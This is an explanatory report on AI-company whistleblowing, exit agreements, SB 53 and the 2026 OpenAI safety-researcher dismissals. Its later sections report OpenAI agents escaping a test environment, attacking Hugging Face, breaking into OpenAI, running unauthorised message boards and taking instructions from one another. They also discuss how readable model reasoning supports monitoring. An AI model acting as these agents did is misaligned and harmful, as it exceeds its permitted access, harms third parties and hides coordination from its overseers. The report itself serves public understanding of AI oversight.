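# Whistleblowers and insider disclosure as an alternative to external AI audits

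## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. People outside a company usually cannot tell whether it follows its framework. One way to find out is an external audit, in which an outside body gets access to the company's records, systems or staff and checks them against the published rules. An employee who already knows of a breach could also report it. Insider disclosure here means that a current or former worker passes on non-public information about risk or misconduct, whether or not the law protects the disclosure. Whistleblower protection is narrower, since it is law that forbids an employer to punish a worker for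 certain reports made to certain recipients. The question is whether employees who can speak safely would verify compliance better than auditors do, or whether their reports are useful only alongside an audit.

### What departing employees signed

What insiders can disclose depends largely on what they have promised their employer. In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. According to Piper's description, reprinted by Futurism, it combined a nondisclosure clause, which covered non-public information, with a nondisparagement clause, which barred them for life from criticising the company, even with facts that were true or public. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. This secrecy was perhaps the worst part for anyone trying to judge OpenAI from outside, because a former safety researcher who stayed silent might have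 had nothing to report or might have signed the agreement, and those who had signed were not free to say so.

OpenAI used employees' equity to hold them to these terms. Employees received part of their compensation as profit participation units, a form of equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. The employment contract required them to sign a general release when they left or give up even their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, but OpenAI's also included the lifelong ban on criticism. An employee who signed and later broke the terms could also lose all of their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

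A court might well have refused to enforce this, because contract law does not generally let one side add a new obligation without giving something in return, and the employees had already earned the units. But few people will challenge a large company in court with most of their savings at stake, and the clause was effective as long as nobody did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. The New York Times reported that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose it.

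OpenAI backed down within days of Vox's report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He added that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the statement. But Windows Central quotes a memo in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that "the team" had caught the problem about a month earlier. Kwon took the blame for its going unnoticed for so long.

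Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. If so, Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released most former staff from it, except those with a mutual agreement, under which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee.

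The reversal left confidentiality duties in place, and anonymous whistleblowers soon filed a complaint about them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. On 1 July 2024 they wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees sign away federal rights, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). This was more serious than a ban on criticism, because a company may ask its staff to keep trade secrets from the press, but SEC rules forbid agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to the regulator.

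Chuck Grassley, a US senator from Iowa whose office had obtained the letter, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers' right to speak up and to receive payment for protected disclosures, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about a concern that the agreements were stifling protected disclosures to the government. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Removing those terms addressed only part of the complaint.

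### The letter of 4 June 2024

Kokotajlo had meanwhile helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which thirteen people published twelve days after OpenAI's message to its former staff. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The six who signed anonymously were all from OpenAI and included every signatory who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He still runs a research team there, according to the page about the case published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

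The Right to Warn letter argues that AI developers hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. Developers have weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories do not expect developers to volunteer the rest, because they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That leaves current and former employees among the few people who can hold developers to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns to anyone except the company, which may be the one failing to act. The signatories argue that ordinary whistleblower law does not fill this gap, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated.

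Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, cited by the legal research institute LawAI, already protected private employees in the state. It bars employers from retaliating against a worker who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. The protection is broad, but it applies only when a law has been broken. In June 2024, safety frameworks were voluntary in the United States. A company that skipped a test it had promised in its framework had generally broken no statute, so an employee who reported the omission could not count on section 1102.5 for protection.

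The signatories also wrote that some of them feared retaliation, "given the history of such cases across the industry". One recent case was OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #8* that the main official reason was a leak, because Aschenbrenner had shared a brainstorming memo with outside researchers six months earlier. By Aschenbrenner's account, he had removed the confidential material first, and the company pointed only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, a safety researcher could reasonably conclude that talking to outside experts was risky even with care.

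The letter asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by blocking vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
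3. It will support open criticism, and let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public as well, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had by then conceded most of the first principle. The fourth was contentious, though it is more limited than a general right to leak. The signatories accept that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should raise concerns through it first. Employees may go straight to the public only while there is no such process. After that, going public is a last resort if the process has failed. A company can therefore largely prevent public disclosures by building a channel that works.

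### The objection from trust

Some of OpenAI's safety staff thought the fourth principle was a mistake. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at the company, argued on X in June 2024 that leaks from a frontier laboratory can be dangerous even when well intended, and that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they thought they should. He expected product teams to respond by keeping those staff out of sensitive meetings. AI companies have raised a related concern with legislators. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

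Achiam's point is a problem for anyone who wants insiders to do the work of auditors. Employees are good sources because colleagues speak freely in front of them. If the right to disclose makes colleagues guarded, safety staff will learn less and won't have much to report, even though they are protected. Auditors don't face quite this difficulty, since everyone knows from the start why they are there.

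The letter contains a partial answer. Its third principle protects trade secrets, and its fourth lets employees disclose confidential matters to the public only when the internal and regulatory routes are missing or have failed. But it does not specify who decides whether a process is "adequate" or has "failed". If a board considers a concern and launches the model anyway, the company will think that the process worked and the employee lost the argument, while the employee may think that the process failed. The independent organisation in the second principle could perhaps decide between them, though the letter gives it no such power.

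Other critics found the letter thin on facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that Kokotajlo's one specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage concerned a release by Microsoft, which denied it. The criticism is fair, but the letter's thinness is weak evidence of how much its signatories had to tell, because people bound by confidentiality agreements would have written a thin letter even if they had a great deal to tell.

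### What companies allow in 2026

Nobody can check a company against these principles without seeing its internal rules, and for a long time hardly any were public. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. It was still the only frontier developer to have done so when AIWI began a campaign on 30 July 2025 urging others to follow, according to a press release carried by the Whistleblowing International Network, or WIN (2025). AIWI argued that such policies contain no trade secrets, so companies lose nothing by publishing them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

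Anthropic later published a policy that covers suspected breaches of its responsible scaling policy, the kind of misconduct that matters for verifying framework compliance. AIWI stresses that other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not released.

The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the institute found public whistleblowing policies at only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also scored each company's rules from 0 to 10 on 29 items, based on published documents and survey answers, and gave 0 where it had no information. Five of the companies appear below, with their average scores and their scores on the four items closest to the letter's demands.

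| Company | Public policy | Average | Contract terms cannot block safety reports | Anonymous two-way channel | Reports to outside AI safety bodies | Disclosure to the media as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its framework | 5.7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
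| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, average 0.5 or less. Google's high marks should be treated with some caution because they rest largely on what Google told the institute. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, praised Google's openness about its whistleblower policy in an interview with Fortune (2025), but the policy is still not public.

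The industry has moved furthest on nondisparagement clauses. Anthropic publicly gave them up in severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI told the institute that it now uses them only where the promise is mutual, and that its confidentiality clauses can limit public disclosure but do not restrict reports inside the company or to regulators. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has since forbidden contracts that block certain safety reports. Meta, by contrast, obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, at $50,000 per breach. The dispute is not about AI risk, but it involves the same type of clause that OpenAI abandoned.

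The institute gives OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous reporting. That looks too harsh, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes an Integrity Line through which its compliance team can write back to a person without learning who they are. But the letter asked for a process that is *verifiably* anonymous, and employees have only the company's assurance that it cannot see the metadata. None of the nine companies scored any points for having a third party certify its whistleblowing system or for measuring whether the system works.

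Under OpenAI's policy, a safety report does not always lead to an investigation. The company lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of an "AI Safety Concern", which goes to the compliance team. The team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and it may refer the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. The policy states that this is not a formal investigation. OpenAI conducts interviews and reviews documents only for "Misconduct", which includes *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies. So if an employee reports that OpenAI missed a step in its own framework, the company reviews who made the decision. It investigates whether the step was missed, which an auditor would want to establish first, only if the lapse looks deliberate or unlawful.

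The policy lets staff report to any government authority, including Congress, the SEC and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI. It does not extend this freedom to reports made to the independent expert organisation that the letter's signatories wanted or, in most places, to the public. It classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. Only an appendix for the European Union mentions that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or nobody acted on an earlier report in time. OpenAI thus still largely fails to meet the fourth principle, which its own employees did most to write. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information,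 a charge they dispute.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) nonetheless rates the January 2026 version as the most comprehensive at any frontier company. AIWI had reviewed the earlier three-page policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI's leadership, and it counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met. Its main reservation, which would apply to any company, is that an internal policy doesn't normally give employees rights they can enforce in court, and the standard American employment contract lets the employer end the job at will. Federal law can also make internal reporting riskier than external reporting. The Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US statute on financial whistleblowers, don't protect a person who reports a securities violation only to their employer and not to the SEC. AIWI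 advises employees with a serious concern to see a lawyer before they use the company's channel.

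## What California's SB 53 lets employees report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and made previously voluntary safety frameworks mandatory for the largest AI developers.

### From promise to legal duty

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large one, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer that doesn't follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

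The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company that skips a test and then announces that it ran the test has probably broken the law both by skipping it and by lying about it.

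Employees can help enforce these duties. A company that breaches its published framework now breaks the law, so section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report the breach. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that employees are legally protected for the first time when they correct what a company says about its framework, but only if they tell the authorities or people inside the company.

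How much there is to report depends on what the company has promised. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no standard for any of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." An employee would struggle to show that a company broke a promise to run tests "where appropriate." A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

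### Reports of violations and reports of danger

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe the company has violated a law. The employee may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for violations of its own rules.

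SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which lets a smaller group, called covered employees, report danger even if the company has broken no law. Their jobs must include assessing or handling the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text published by FindLaw, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report this, or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate.

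The definition of catastrophic risk, also on FindLaw, is narrow. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

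SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could no longer lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. But the law does not mention former employees, the people OpenAI's agreement was designed to bind.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses it in good faith is entitled to a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. The update requirement presupposes an investigation, but OpenAI's policy sends most safety concerns to a review that the company says is not a formal investigation.

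The channel is meant to be anonymous, but LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, especially if only a few employees have access to the channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief but is protected from retaliation only with reasonable cause, so someone who sincerely reports a concern on weak evidence could be unprotected.

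An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Shifting the burden of proof helps employees because an employer rarely writes down that it fired someone for speaking up. LawAI notes that the shift helps any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, including those who aren't covered employees.

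A judge can also order a temporary injunction while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the whistleblower rules. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

It is less clear what damages an employee would receive. Luskin objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and that it still permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. But SB 53 adds its remedies to those in other California laws, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), reads SB 53 as allowing damages for any harm suffered.

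### A skipped test

Suppose a large developer's framework requires it to test, before each release, whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company is behind schedule, so it releases the model without running the test, and four people know this.

| Who knows | What they can report with protection | To whom | Source of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | The breach, and also the danger if it reaches the catastrophic threshold | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, or the anonymous channel; for the breach, any government agency | Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 |
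| Engineer on another team | The breach | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate; access to the anonymous channel is uncertain | Section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | Probably nothing | The contractor can write to the attorney general, but at their own risk | None, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing | The evaluator can also write to the attorney general at their own risk | None |

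The researcher needs only good reason to think that the framework required the test and that nobody ran it, and does not have to show that the model is dangerous. The company's records would normally show whether the test was required and whether it was run. If the framework had not required the test, the researcher would need to argue that releasing the model created a catastrophic risk, and the engineer would have no protection under either section.

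The engineer might be a covered employee after all, but courts have yet to decide how broadly to read the term. LawAI observes that unauthorised access to a model can be a critical safety incident, so the term could include anyone who works on information security. A narrower reading would include only the safety team, or even just the part of it that deals with catastrophic risk.

Excluding contractors is a serious gap because AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their contractors' practices as well as their own, since California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two businesses jointly responsible as employers.

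The evaluator's position is worse, which matters for whether insiders can replace auditors. An evaluator hired to run the missing test would know at once that it had not taken place. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved, so the evaluator could also spot a false claim there. But SB 53 does not stop the company from ending the evaluator's contract over a report to the state. The law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a skipped test is not such an incident, and the provision does not protect anyone from retaliation.

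If the attorney general receives a report, he can investigate and sue. The public may hear nothing in the meantime, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 he must produce an anonymised annual summary of them.

A real dispute from 2026 resembles this example. In May OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, called the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign the model a risk tier for each. According to Forlini, the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project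 says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that the company had also denied an earlier allegation.

The Midas Project found from public documents alone that the tiers were missing. But those documents don't show whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately or never made the assessments. An OpenAI safety researcher would probably know, and both sections would protect them if they told the attorney general.

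### How far the criticisms hold

Several groups that had supported early drafts were disappointed with the final law. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause so much damage. LawAI shares some of this concern. On its reading, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents would not either. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out falls outside the definition, however large. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, can cover a danger of significant harm to a single person.

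An employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof of it, so Rosenberg's objection is somewhat overstated. An employee can also report a breach of SB 53 before anyone is hurt. The Public Press reports that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, with an exception for a predicted catastrophe, but this seems to be a misreading. Most types of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that term determines which employees are covered and doesn't limit what they can report.

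The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also objected to the phrase "specific and substantial danger", which they called too subjective. They argued that existing law already protected AI company employees who report violations. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's vote, reprints their letter. Section 1102.5 did already protect these employees, but it gave little protection to those reporting framework breaches until SB 53 made such breaches unlawful.

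LawAI stresses that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53. This answers most of the complaints about the high threshold and the unclear definition of a covered employee, at least for checking compliance with the framework. The engineer in the example does not need to estimate deaths or work on safety. The protection helps much less when the danger falls outside the framework's commitments.

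In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether SB 53 would have protected an employee who had foreseen the risk and warned a government body. A covered employee would have needed reason to expect catastrophic harm. But any employee could have reported the problem if OpenAI's published framework promised containment measures that the company was not using.

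LawAI's argument does not help contractors, though, and neither section protects an employee who goes to the press or the public, even when danger is imminent. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended its narrow coverage, telling the Public Press that broader coverage would lead more people to use the protections unfairly, at the expense of companies' trade secrets. That is a reasonable worry about public disclosure, but a weak argument against protecting a contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general.

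The fine for retaliation is also small. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, which will hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million. LawAI concedes that a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more. But the employee would have to bring that lawsuit, perhaps after losing their job and with their vested equity in dispute.

A report of danger may not lead to any action, even when the employee who makes it is well protected. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general can, however, seek penalties when a company breaches its framework.

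### Which companies it binds, and its use so far

On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. The count is probably too low now. SB 53 creates no public register of the companies it binds, and outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used to train a model. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", and Google easily passes the revenue test, so both are likely candidates. The law firm Steptoe adds in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates' revenue could include major investors' revenue. But the statute counts a company as a developer's affiliate only if one controls the other or the same party controls both, so an ordinary minority stake would not be enough.

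SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to follow a framework and run an anonymous reporting channel. Employees of smaller frontier developers can report false statements about catastrophic risk, but they can't report a skipped test as a breach of the law's framework rule.

No employee report or retaliation claim under SB 53 appears to have become public. This is weak evidence of how often employees use the law, since the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 could lead to the first retaliation claim, depending on what they disclosed and to whom.

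Attorney General Rob Bonta has meanwhile pursued OpenAI by other means. His office announced a subpoena in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and he sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while testing dangerous models, but its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

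The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an official with legal power to demand documents can struggle to learn what happens inside an AI company. An employee could at least tell the official which documents to ask for.

### The audits that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 as well as whistleblower protections. The California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of the audit requirement among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Legislature's analysis of the 2 September 2025 version still described contractors as protected, but by 5 September the amendments had removed them from the whistleblower provisions. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told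 the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not say who had asked for them.

The final law requires a company's framework to describe its approach to third-party assessment of catastrophic risk. This is weaker than requiring an external audit, because no outsider has to check whether the company followed the rest of the framework. Since January 2026, California has therefore relied on employees, watchdogs who read public documents, and the companies' own reports to reveal breaches.

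Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and are required whether or not anyone has complained, so an auditor could find a skipped test that no employee was willing to report. In California, the omission might never be discovered, though a willing employee could report it the day after the release.

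### The federal proposals

Congress is considering broader protection for insiders. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware proposed nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the proposals would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. They would also bar agreements made before a dispute arises that force employees into arbitration. The amendment covers contractors, and Luskin reads the original bill as already covering contractors and former employees.

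Neither proposal had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They also describe whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a wider bipartisan draft. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in mid-November. On 3 December, lawmakers were still debating what to put in the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

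The federal whistleblower proposals would fill many of the gaps in SB 53, but they would not require companies to follow their own frameworks. That requirement comes from SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Public Press reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. If California lost this requirement, an employee who reported a skipped test would again have to show that skipping it broke another law or, under the federal proposals, that it created a substantial and specific danger.

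## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

SB 53 protects employees who take a concern to officials or managers, but the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 was largely about contact with private safety organisations. OpenAI had itself asked one of these organisations, METR, to investigate a serious incident, so the case also shows how an outside investigator gets its information.

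### METR's investigation

After hundreds of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, who was working for METR under contract. The visit was originally planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them much fuller records because they had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

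OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR answered seven questions, none about whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework, so the investigation checked the company only indirectly.

Within these limits, METR learned a good deal by speaking in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several mentioned that since at least May the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards like the one they used to coordinate the attack. Another noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took instructions from one another, but METR had no remit to look into that. METR could hardly have learned either fact from July's records.

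OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR also admits in a footnote that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls on drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator that depends on the company for its next invitation has a reason to be tactful.

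METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, but Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs that members of Congress had requested. OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that METR's assessment had informed its analysis, but METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

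*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, 2026) reports that on 12 September Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" "a great idea". An evaluator with such access could presumably look up records directly instead of waiting for OpenAI's staff to assemble them. Later that month OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals became public two days later.

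### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

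On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Each also described on X what the company had told them.

Korbak reports that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The reason, which he says OpenAI gave him only orally, was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. He could still have broken a rule without realising it.

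Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but some new designs could make that harder. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The disagreement is presumably over whether he removed enough and whether he had permission to share the materials.

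Wang's case is different because the reason she says OpenAI gave her, that she had accessed an executive's email, doesn't involve outside organisations. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. She nonetheless warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Her warning may be correct, but it doesn't follow from the reason OpenAI gave her.

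OpenAI replied in writing on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" and said its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

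OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. On 1 September The Information had also published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model and how hard it might be to monitor. The three researchers deny they were its source and say the article undermined their work. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

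Later in October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. Disappearing messages could look like concealment, but they are also a common privacy setting. They make either side's account harder to check. Greenblatt had been one of METR's three investigators, so some of those chats may have been part of Korbak's job. The dismissed researchers insist that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

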